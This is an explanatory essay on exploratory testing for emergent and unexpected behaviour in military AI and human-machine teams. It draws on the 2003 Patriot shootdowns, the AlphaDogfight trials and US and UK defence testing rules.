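# Exploratory testing for unexpected behaviour in military AI and human-machine teams

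## Emergent behaviour in human-machine teams

Armed forces try out new equipment before they field it, a process called test and evaluation. Testers run the equipment under recorded conditions, measure what it does, and judge whether it is fit for its job. When artificial intelligence (AI) controls part of the equipment, and people and other machines work alongside it, the combination can behave in ways that no single part shows and that nobody planned. Exploratory testing is the search for such behaviour. Testers choose what to try next based on what they have just learned, whereas in confirmatory testing they check a behaviour against a criterion, both specified in advance.

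Test and evaluation has two main stages. Developmental testing takes place while engineers design and build a system, to find faults and inform their work. In operational testing, typical users operate the system in realistic conditions so that officials can decide whether to field it. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls for government test teams to join AI projects from the beginning, because developers keep refining a learned model and each refinement needs evaluation. It lists emergent behaviour and human-machine teaming among the things to test early, before rework becomes expensive.

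*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a report from the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), lists four things to decide when planning a test at any stage: the tasks the system has to do, the outcomes to measure, the conditions that testers expect to affect those outcomes, and the test points, which are the combinations of conditions to run. Tests planned this way miss surprises when nobody expects a condition to matter, because that condition is left off the list and no test point covers it.

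### From tool to team

A human-machine team is a group of people and AI systems that share a task, with each able to change what the other does. A pilot who sets an autopilot to hold altitude is using a tool, not working in a team. In a hypothetical example of a team, the pilot of a crewed aircraft directs two uncrewed aircraft in a search for enemy radars. Each uncrewed aircraft picks its own route and reports what it finds. The pilot moves them between search areas based on those reports, and their next reports depend on where the pilot has sent them.

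Porter and colleagues set a stricter test for what they call true teammates. Each must be able to influence the other's situation, and both must work towards a common higher-level goal and coordinate their actions or decisions. By that standard, they argue, most systems marketed as teammates are tools. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) likewise found that the US military had so far concentrated on AI that augments people. Its committee expected the relationship to change, and took up one briefer's suggestion to think of AI as "a teammate of a different species".

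The label matters less to a tester than it might seem. Porter and colleagues point out that mutual influence is enough to produce accidental emergence, even between systems that share no goal and exchange no messages.

### Four kinds of emergent behaviour

Porter and colleagues use "emergence" to mean that parts interact and the interaction has effects that no part has on its own. They object to the common use of "emergent" to mean unexpected or bad, because emergent behaviour can be expected or unexpected, and desirable or undesirable. They also treat emergence as a matter of degree, and consider the behaviour's impact the useful measure of it.

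Much of military doctrine aims to produce emergent behaviour that is expected and desirable. In the invented flight, one uncrewed aircraft can measure only the direction of a radar signal, but two aircraft some distance apart can cross their bearings to locate the radar, as the designers planned.

People manage expected but undesirable behaviour through procedures. Suppose the two aircraft jam each other's sensors when they fly within 3 km of each other (an invented figure). The designers know about the interference, a separation rule is meant to prevent it, and testers check whether the rule works.

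The usual example of unexpected but desirable behaviour comes from a 2019 experiment in which Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained software agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. They rewarded the agents only for staying hidden or finding the hiders, not for using objects. Over many rounds, the hiders learned to wall themselves in with boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place first. Later, the seekers learned to ride across the floor on top of a box, which the simulator's physics happened to allow, though people may disagree about whether that was desirable. Porter and colleagues accept that desirable surprises occur but consider them rare, and they think searching for them is a poor use of test resources.

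Testers look for behaviour that is both unexpected and undesirable. Suppose one of two uncrewed aircraft flies behind a ridge during a search and loses its radio link. The other climbs to relay the signal, as programmed. The pilot has noticed over dozens of flights that an aircraft usually climbs when it has found something, so the pilot sends the first aircraft over to help. Nobody is then searching the ground behind the ridge, even though the link software and the relay both worked and the pilot drew a sensible inference from experience.

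Many unpleasant surprises are not emergent behaviour. Porter and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that cannot distinguish a road from other surfaces and takes a shortcut through a cornfield. This may surprise the car's developers, but the behaviour follows from the car alone. They left part of the operating conditions out of the design and the tests.

Testers still have to find both kinds of problem, because the damage is the same and nobody can tell which kind has occurred on the range until it is diagnosed. The distinction affects where to look and what to repair. More varied tests of the car by itself would have exposed the cornfield problem, and changing the car would fix it, but testing each aircraft by itself would never expose the problem at the ridge.

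### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Real accidents tend to mix the two, as in the best-documented case in air defence, which involves Patriot, a US Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Its radar follows each object in the sky as a "track", a computer classifies the track, and a crew in a control station oversees the launchers. An operator must authorise firing in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

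*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot, however, works at lower altitudes, in crowded and ambiguous airspace. When the Army first fielded it in the 1980s, the guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews faced Iraqi Scuds. Ballistic missiles leave too little time for step-by-step human control, and automatic mode appeared to work against them, so the Army came to rely on it.

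On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors, starting with Patriot's classification rules. Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, partly by their flight profile. The criteria were very broad because they had to cover the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado matched them as it started its descent.

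Identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground station sends a radio query and equipment on the aircraft answers with a code, should have caught the mistake. The battery queried the Tornado and got no answer. Ground crew had checked the aircraft's encrypted channel, Mode 4, before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches at the proper times, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a kind of power failure that might give the crew no warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes.

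The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought this might explain the missing codes, and that a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder.

That left the judgement of the crew at the console. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had concentrated on generic threats and included little about false alarms. The Ministry of Defence says they had about a minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had under ten seconds. If they had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed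 in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators blamed the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, and listed those rules among the causes.

Commanders responded with a safeguard that helped to cause the next loss. Hawley describes how Patriot units put their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had taken a second look. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion level ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the units should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and the track was already classified as hostile, so a launcher fired when it was brought to ready. With no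 ballistic missile there, the interceptor's seeker locked onto a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot was killed.

This second shootdown is the clearer case of emergence. Standby was a reasonable precaution, automatic mode did what its designers intended, and the order made sense to the officer who gave it. The false track was the only malfunction, and it became lethal because it combined with these other factors. The Tornado's loss owes more to omission, since somebody could have found the broad criteria and the silent power failure by examining Patriot and the aircraft separately. Even so, those faults led to a launch only in combination with the missing codes, the poor communications and the crew's training to trust the system.

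A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole war and identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 identification performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air defence systems shared too little information to form a reliable common picture. Patriot's largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. Over 30 days, Patriot had nine ballistic missile engagements while the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The task force estimated that the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very improbable failure could be expected to occur.

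The same task force judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties. Patriot would have passed a test that measured only its ability to stop ballistic missiles.

According to Hawley, a series of operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and information about it did not reach operator training. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, and no test checked this assumption. Hawley therefore traces the accidents to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders made years earlier. *Machine Failing* (2024) places the blame similarly, using the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases in a theory of how flawed acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents. Hawley is not neutral, having argued against the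 Army's reliance on automatic mode since 1992. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board independently reached much the same view of crew training and trust in the machine.

Afterwards, the Army changed its training and added oversight of firing decisions. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of Patriot software, particularly when events did not go as planned and operators faced situations they had not trained for.

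The pattern seen with Patriot appeared again in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy Super Hornets over the Red Sea and shot one down. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the data link between ships and aircraft had been out for about three hours that evening and IFF faults had gone largely unaddressed for weeks, yet watchstanders believed that both systems were working. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites a lack of integrated training between the cruiser and the rest of the group. One official told investigators that the group had rushed through its joint training as a checklist, with no chance to say "that does not work" and try something else.

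### Why such behaviour is hard to foresee

People change how they work when they work with a machine. An overloaded operator may stop monitoring the automation to keep up with other tasks, while operators with too little to do become bored and complacent. Because complacency takes time to develop, Porter and colleagues doubt that a short test with new operators will reveal it, and they want crews to use a system for a long period before formal testing starts. The National Academies add that users hand over more work to the machine as their confidence grows, so the division of labour that testers measure in the first month may have changed by the sixth.

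Machine-learning models add a difficulty that Patriot did not have in 2003, because engineers had written Patriot's engagement logic and could, in principle, read through it. A model learns its behaviour from examples and may have millions or billions of parameters with no straightforward meaning. Small changes in input can alter its output. The Department of Defense concludes that testers cannot readily generalise from the cases they have run to those they have not, even for a model working alone.

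When several such systems work together, each becomes part of the others' environment. Porter and colleagues warn that one system's choices can create situations that never came up in another's training, and that the resulting odd behaviour can spread to a third system that depends on the second. They found little theory to predict when this will happen, and they expect tests of systems in pairs to miss some of it. In the invented flight, for example, the pilot could pass a test with either uncrewed aircraft, and the two aircraft could pass a test together, because the search area goes uncovered only when the ridge, the relay climb and the pilot's habit all occur on the same flight.

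## How searching for surprises differs from confirming expected tactics

Porter and colleagues set two main aims for testing emergence in military systems: to confirm that expected, desirable behaviour works, and to reduce the chance that unexpected, undesirable behaviour occurs. Confirmatory testing suits the first aim, because testers can specify beforehand what the behaviour is and how often it must succeed. They cannot write a criterion for behaviour that nobody has thought of, so the second aim needs exploratory testing. Exploratory testing only finds the behaviour, and the risk in service falls when engineers change the system or commanders change the procedures.

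### The pincer

Testers can use both kinds of test on the invented flight, in which one pilot directs two uncrewed aircraft against enemy radars. Suppose the designers expect a pincer tactic to succeed. The pilot picks a radar, and the uncrewed aircraft fly round it on opposite sides and close in together to divide its crew's attention. Before the first trial, the testers define success as both aircraft reaching their positions within 20 seconds of each other, without the pilot having to correct their routes. The pincer succeeds in 27 of 30 trials.

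Suppose also that pilots sometimes fly forward to watch the end of the attack. An uncrewed aircraft leaving the radar takes the shortest way back, which occasionally passes just in front of the crewed aircraft at the same height. The routing software works as designed and the pilot breaks no rule. This near miss happens in 1% of sorties, and nobody knows about it yet. All these figures are invented.

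Real flights now resemble the example. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes a fighter pilot giving high-level directions to a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, one of a new class of uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that several of these jets have also flown in formation and carried out air combat tactics together for the first time.

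The table compares the two kinds of test for the pincer. A test oracle is whatever the tester uses to recognise that an observed behaviour is wrong.

| | Confirmatory test | Exploratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the pincer succeed as often as it must? | What else do the pilot and aircraft do together, and could any of it cause harm? |
| Choice of scenarios | Testers fix them before the first trial, to match expected use | Testers choose each one after seeing the last, and favour odd or stressful conditions |
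| Test oracle | The criterion written beforehand | Safety limits, operators' comments, earlier flights and the testers' own judgement |
| Statistics | A success rate with a margin of error | A count of behaviours found and conditions tried, with no rate for service use |
| Role of the tester | Follow the plan and keep conditions steady | Notice something odd, ask why, and change the next sortie |
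| End point | The planned number of trials | Time runs out, or new sorties stop producing new behaviour |
| Product | A verdict on the tactic | Descriptions of behaviours and how to reproduce them |

Exploratory testers have the most trouble with the oracle, the means of judging whether a system behaved correctly. Porter and colleagues give the example of a "Smokey SAM", which test ranges use to imitate the smoke plume of a surface-to-air missile. If an autonomous fighter ignores one, it may have a dangerous fault, or it may have correctly recognised that the device was no threat. Testers watching from outside would struggle to tell which.

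### What thirty trials can show

The pincer succeeded in 27 of 30 trials, or 90%, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98% (the 95% confidence interval). If the requirement were 80%, the testers could not yet report with much confidence that the pincer meets it, because a tactic with a true success rate of 80% would do at least this well in about one of every eight series of 30 trials.

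The same 30 trials reveal much less about the near miss. If it has probability p on each sortie and the sorties are independent, the probability that n sorties all pass without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01 and n = 30, this is 0.99³⁰, so the testers have about a 74% chance of finishing the whole series without seeing the near miss.

To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, they need (1 − p)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

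n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.01 the right-hand side is about 298.1, so they need 299 trials. A behaviour that occurs in one sortie in ten needs only 29 trials, and one that occurs in one sortie in a thousand needs 2,995. Thirty trials are thus about enough to expose a common fault. (Turned round, the formula also gives an upper limit on how common a behaviour can be after a series of trials without it.)

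All of this assumes that the trials are independent and representative. They are not independent if one pilot flies all 30 and happens never to go forward to watch. They are not representative if the range's safety rules keep the crewed aircraft 20 km back (another invented figure), because the near miss then cannot happen, however many trials are run. The formula also assumes that somebody notices the near miss when it occurs, but it may go unnoticed if the instruments record only when the aircraft reach their positions.

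Exploratory testers can improve their odds of finding a behaviour, without flying more sorties, by making it more likely to occur. If pilots go forward to watch in one sortie in ten, and the near miss follows one time in ten when they do, it occurs in 1% of sorties overall. A tester who hears a pilot mention the habit can ask pilots to go forward on every sortie. The chance of missing the behaviour in 30 sorties then drops from 74% to 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

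### How a confirmed tactic can hide a hazard

The near miss is rare, and it also happens after both aircraft have reached their positions. Under the testers' definition, a sortie in which an uncrewed aircraft almost hits the pilot therefore still counts as a success. Even 300 trials could improve the estimate of the success rate while leaving the hazard unreported.

Some published advice on analysing human-machine teams leaves room for this mistake. In *Developing the Human Machine Teaming (HMT) Ecosystem*, MacAllister, Nicolas and colleagues (2023) reduce the purpose of performance analysis to finding out whether the friendly side wins and, if not, why. MacAllister works at General Atomics, which builds uncrewed aircraft, and the other contributors include the commander of an Air Force operational test unit. Read literally, their scheme has analysts look for causes only after a defeat, but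 the near miss happens during victories. Elsewhere in the paper, they call for special simulations that try to make the software fail, which is closer to exploratory testing.

The US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the military's research agency, trained AI agents to dogfight in simulation, where they consistently beat human pilots. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, however, those simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. The agents' win rate was accurate, but it did not show that some of their manoeuvres might have broken a real aircraft. The developers added structural limits before the agents flew a real jet.

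### Why a search cannot supply a success rate

Counting exploratory sorties towards the success rate as well would save money but distort the results. The tester who asked the pilot to go forward every time can expect about three near misses in 30 sorties, a rate of 10%, when the rate in service is 1%. The pincer's success rate would probably shift too, since a pilot busy following the attack has less attention for directing it.

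Analysts can sometimes correct for this. If they know that pilots go forward in one sortie in ten, they can multiply the 10% by that share and recover the 1%. But they need a reliable figure for how often each condition occurs in service, and exploratory testers often reach conditions for which nobody has one. Testers also return to whatever looked strange, so a single awkward combination may account for half the log.

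After a hundred varied sorties, testers may notice that the pincer has never failed at dusk. With so many conditions to compare, a few such streaks will occur by chance, and testers cannot confirm a pattern using the same sorties in which they found it. They have to state it as a prediction and fly new trials to test it.

Hazards change in the same way. Once the testers know about the near miss, they can write a criterion for it, for example that no uncrewed aircraft may come within 500 m of the crewed one (an invented limit). Confirmatory tests can then check for the hazard, and the team can repeat them after every software change.

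### One manoeuvre, two verdicts

The near miss discussed so far was plainly bad, but testers also find behaviour that competent people judge in opposite ways. The AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020 produced a well-known example. DARPA invited eight teams to build AI agents to fly simulated F-16s in one-on-one gun fights. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) gives the organisers' account. An agent from Heron Systems, a small company, won the final between AI agents by 16 kills to 4, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their fights.

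Aggressive, very accurate head-on gun attacks were key to Heron's success. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) describes how Heron's agent turned straight towards the opponent, fired as the two closed, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision.

Heron's winning move would have broken the safety rules that human pilots follow in training. The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022), the current edition of its training rules, normally requires at least 500 feet between fighters manoeuvring against each other by day. It also requires attackers to stop any gun attack at more than 135 degrees of aspect once they are inside 9,000 feet. Aspect is measured from the target's tail, so 180 degrees is nose to nose and the rule covers attacks from the front.

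In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, the commander sees an advantage in the AI agent's head-on shot. Training forbids the shot, so most pilots never develop the habit of taking it. It would rarely be worth trying anyway, since a head-on pass leaves them only about three seconds to track, aim and fire while avoiding the other aircraft. The agent could do it repeatedly. Scharre (2023), in *AI’s Inhuman Advantage*, likewise presents the shot as a tactic the machine discovered for itself, and as evidence that AI may be valuable in war because it fights differently from people.

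Both readings have some merit. The agent broke no rule of the contest, and the training limits exist partly because the aircraft in an exercise are on the same side and no one is meant to be hurt. But some of the danger would remain in combat, since a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage, as the Center for Public Integrity points out. The tactic also depended partly on the simulation, which DeMay and colleagues acknowledge gave agents perfect information about the state of the fight. The 5–0 score does not show whether the risk of debris is acceptable, because a commander might accept it for a cheap uncrewed jet flying alone and refuse it for one with a crewed aircraft close behind.

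In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), programme manager Dan Javorsek said the goal was to earn fighter pilots' respect by showing that an agent could learn basic manoeuvres. He also said the agent had won in a "limited environment". A scoreboard was a reasonable measure for that goal, since DARPA had not set out to find hazards.

By the time AI agents fought real aircraft, in 2023, the emphasis had changed. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes how agents flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, against ordinary piloted F-16s. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but never needed to during the dogfights. The head of the Test Pilot School told The Debrief that the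 agents never violated the training rules during the campaign. The Air Force has not released the results of the fights. DARPA's new programme manager, Ryan Hefron, told Breaking Defense (2024) that asking who won did not capture the nuance of the testing.

### Whether to look for welcome surprises

Porter and colleagues think it is a poor use of test resources to look for unfamiliar manoeuvres that could win fights. They name the discovery of new solutions as one of the reasons for wanting AI, but warn that such discoveries are hard to produce on purpose and that a development strategy that depends on them will probably run into trouble.

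Scharre argues that the US military should search more for surprises by investing in prototypes, experiments and wargames that reveal what AI does differently. His evidence comes largely from games. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, it played one move that it estimated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Scharre also acknowledges that such systems often perform badly when the rules change even slightly.

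His examples weaken Porter and colleagues' position less than they might seem to. Game-playing agents find their novel moves during training, over enormous numbers of simulated games that each take few resources to run. A test team with a few dozen flights can't run nearly that many trials. Overlooking a collision hazard, which may kill a pilot, is also worse than overlooking a clever tactic, which loses some performance. And a crew could not rely on a clever tactic until somebody had confirmed it in new trials, which would take more flying. It makes sense to leave the search for new tactics to developers and wargamers, and to use scarce test flights to look for hazards.

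That division of labour is harder to maintain once the search begins. Testers looking for unfamiliar behaviour do not know in advance whether it will be useful or harmful, so they will also find some welcome surprises and have to decide what to do with them. If they log everything unfamiliar as a fault, the developers may train out something useful. Porter and colleagues themselves say that testers need better methods to "differentiate brilliance from blunders".

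Greg Search, a test pilot, was the first US Air Force pilot to operate a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the YFQ-42A. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) writes that pilots have learned to treat any surprise from a machine as a malfunction. But an AI agent can do something that is both correct and unexpected, and a pilot who overrides every such choice loses the benefit of having an agent. Search therefore wants the Air Force to write a manual for supervising agents of any type, so that operators can judge surprises on their merits.

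The manual would grade tasks by how hard they are for the agent, which may have little to do with how hard they are for a person. An agent that learned to support ground troops inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to the same support mission in an area of a different shape. Simulators would estimate how reliably the agent performs each task. The manual would also treat the operator's limited attention as part of the risk, because a pilot racing to intercept an enemy may be able to send a command only once every five minutes.

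The flight that Search describes gives the argument little support. It was the first live flight of the autonomy software on one of these aircraft, and the agent had the simple task of holding an altitude and speed and working out which way to turn to stay inside a marked area. It made an inappropriate turn. Search intervened, as pilots have always done, and commanded a preplanned heading to make the aircraft less likely to turn in another unexpected direction and possibly cause a mid-air collision. The surprise on this flight was a mistake, and Search's article includes no flight on which the agent's surprising choice turned out to be the better one.

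The YFQ-42 produced another surprise with an ordinary cause when one crashed in April 2026. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* traces the accident to a glitch in a newly designed autopilot. For the first few seconds, a pilot in another aircraft may be unable to tell an autopilot fault from an agent's unusual decision, and those seconds may be all the time the pilot has. The Patriot crews of 2003, who had learned to trust their system, show what can happen when operators trust a machine too much.

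None of this refutes Search, who is answering a different question from Porter and colleagues. They advise testers on what to spend money looking for, while Search advises operators on what to do when a surprise occurs. A crew could follow both sets of advice. Search's plan is weaker in its estimates of reliability. A simulator can show how often an agent completes a task that somebody thought to simulate, but not how often it will behave in a way that nobody has yet seen. Search concedes part of this, noting that a bug in the latest update could defeat even an agent with ten thousand years of perfect training data.

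MacAllister and colleagues would avoid much of the difficulty by building agents on tactics that pilots already know, since familiar behaviour is easier to trust. They add that people's willingness to accept non-intuitive solutions will depend heavily on how serious the threat is. But familiarity is a poor test of safety. Pilots in the invented flight would find nothing strange in an aircraft taking the shortest way home, even though it nearly hits them by doing so. A minimum distance between aircraft, written down before the flight, would catch this and still allow an odd route that kept well clear.

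## What defence rules require and who is responsible

Testers on the invented flight can set their own minimum distance between aircraft, but defence policy determines whether they have to look for hazards like the near miss, and who must act when a hazard involves another service's equipment. In the United States, two binding documents mention emergent behaviour by name, and two recent guidebooks offer advice on it.

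### Binding duties in the United States

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The directive's testing rules, reprinted in the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), require realistic developmental and operational testing of these weapons, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". If engineers change the software after the first operational tests, testers must check that critical safety features still work and identify any new operating states.

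If the uncrewed aircraft in the pincer carry missiles, they count as semi-autonomous weapons because the pilot picks the radar to attack, so the directive applies. If the same aircraft are unarmed and only search for radars, the directive does not apply, although the relay climb at the ridge could mislead the pilot just as easily. The guidebook recommends applying the directive's principles to all autonomous systems, but the recommendation is not binding.

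The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) closes part of this gap because it covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems whether or not they are weapons. It governs operational testing and live-fire testing, which examines how well systems survive attack and how much damage their weapons do. Testers may choose whether to test an AI model by itself, but they must test it inside the whole system, including its interaction with other components and with the human-machine team. They must characterise emergent behaviour as the system learns and changes, and the programme's test team must document any behaviour that is "unexpected or emergent". The evaluation must also consider whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time.

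The manual requires some searching for unexpected behaviour, which is a heavier duty than recording it. Test organisations must combine live equipment with simulation to allow "thorough exploration of the operational space", including failure states. But the manual sets no minimum amount of exploration. A programme manager who ran the confirmatory trials and a modest set of simulations, and recorded any unexpected behaviour they saw, could plausibly claim to have complied.

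The manual also defines emergent behaviour more narrowly than Porter and colleagues do, as unexpected behaviour that arises when simple components interact "within a complex AI system". The uncovered ground behind the ridge resulted from the interaction of a pilot and two aircraft, so it fits this definition poorly. Testers would still have to record it as an unexpected outcome, but a team that planned its search around the definition might look only inside each aircraft's software.

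A larger gap is that the manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, as OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents and Heron's dogfighting agent did. A weapon that relies on such a model still falls under Directive 3000.09, so its testers must analyse emergent behaviour without matching procedures in the manual.

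The directive is due to change. It was last updated in January 2023, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The testing rules described here are from the 2023 edition, so anyone planning a test campaign should check which edition is in force.

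### What the guidebooks add

The September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems states that it "is not a directive". It recommends methods that the binding documents do not specify, including automated searches for unusual results and runtime assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a trusted backup when the system is about to exceed its limits. It also acknowledges that the Department of Defense's measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature. The February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems is also advisory, and it leaves emerging issues with generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions. Testers of these kinds of AI therefore get limited help from that guidebook and none from the manual.

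A programme can make advice binding by writing it into a contract. Under the manual, test organisations help programme managers shape contracts so that testers can obtain the developer's training data, models and training methods. Without these, testers may struggle to explain unexpected behaviour.

Binding rules can have little effect in practice. Another Pentagon instruction requires developmental testing to start while officials are still writing a system's requirements, but the September guidebook says testers have often had minimal involvement at that stage.

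### Britain and the 2023 declaration

The UK Ministry of Defence separates duty from advice more visibly. Its policy publications usually have two parts, a directive that staff must follow and guidance that they should follow. The AI directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), makes senior officers in the ministry's main organisations personally answerable for responsible AI there. Testers can therefore take a problem to a named officer, though that officer has limited power over equipment that belongs to another organisation.

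Britain and the United States have also both endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. According to the September guidebook, 58 nations have endorsed it, including France, Japan and Australia but not Russia, China or India. They agree that military AI should undergo rigorous testing within well-defined uses and throughout its life. They also agree on safeguards for unintended behaviour, such as the ability to switch off a deployed system, which implies that testing will miss some of this behaviour. Testing within defined uses suits confirmatory work better than exploration, because a surprise may begin when somebody uses a system in a way that nobody defined.

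### When the fault lies between two programmes

Both US documents assign most duties separately for each system. Porter and colleagues ask what happens when one system causes problems in another. If an Air Force system triggers unexpected behaviour in an Army system, who tests for it and who fixes it?

Suppose one of the hypothetical uncrewed aircraft descends steeply past an Army missile battery on its way home, and the battery's software classifies it as an incoming missile. Both systems have passed their own tests. The Army could narrow its criteria for a missile, the Air Force could make the descent shallower, or commanders could route aircraft away from the battery. Each remedy puts the burden on somebody different. A Patriot battery misclassified the Tornado in a similar way when it shot it down in 2003.

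Directive 3000.09 partly answers the question about testing. It requires the service that owns a weapon to arrange monitoring to identify when changes in the weapon's design or "operational environment" call for more tests. A new Air Force aircraft is a change in the battery's environment, so the Army would have to test. But the Army can do that only if it hears about the aircraft, and it might not hear about the steep descent if the Air Force introduces it in a routine software update. The monitoring rule does not settle who pays for the repair.

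Officials also differ on who is responsible when something goes wrong. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of AI. The Department of Defense guidebook says that when a system acts without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user towards the designer, developer and tester. These positions are compatible, since one concerns lawful use and the other safe design. But it would be unreasonable to expect the battery's crew to foresee an interaction that two test programmes had missed.

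A central authority could test the battery and the aircraft together and order whichever repair cost least overall. It could keep one record of unexpected behaviour, so that the Army learned of behaviour the Air Force had already seen. It would also have no programme of its own to protect, whereas a programme manager answers for a budget and a schedule and has little reason to spend money or time on a fault that appears in someone else's equipment.

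A central authority would struggle with the number of possible combinations of systems. The Pentagon's operational test office had 173 programmes on its oversight list in 2025. If each were a single system, they would form 173 × 172 / 2 = 14,878 pairs and 848,046 groups of three. Most of these combinations will never occur in service, but someone has to work out which ones will, and reassess them as software updates change how the systems interact. A central office would also know each design less well than its engineers do, and an extra approval step could delay every update.

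Leaving the work to each programme avoids much of that delay. Each programme's engineers have the code and the test data, and they can often repair a fault in the week they find it. But each programme then tests against its own stand-in for other programmes' equipment, which may be out of date. The Army's simulated aircraft, for example, may still descend the way the real one did last year. Several programmes may also pay to build the same simulation, yet all leave a combination of systems untested because each assumes another is responsible for it.

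Splitting responsibility for testing between programmes and a central office looks more workable than giving it all to either one. Each programme would test every change to its own system against shared, up-to-date models of the surrounding systems. The central office would maintain those models, choose which combinations of systems to test in the limited number of live trials, and decide who repairs a fault when two services disagree. It would not need to approve each update, but it would need technical staff and the authority to overrule a service.

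The Pentagon is centralising its drone work, though not mainly to improve testing. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for uncrewed systems. In September 2026 Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan for the command to begin work by October 2027. Its approved mission, to build and sustain affordable uncrewed systems quickly, does not mention testing. The command could order two drone programmes to cooperate, but it is less clear that it could order changes to an Army missile battery. Officers whose main task is to field drones quickly would also be poorly placed to judge whether those drones were ready.

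### Fewer testers and faster fielding

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons, to judge weapons independently. The office oversees operational testing across all the services, and under Directive 3000.09 it helps coordinate the monitoring of autonomous weapons after fielding. These duties bring it closer than any other office to being responsible for the problem at the battery.

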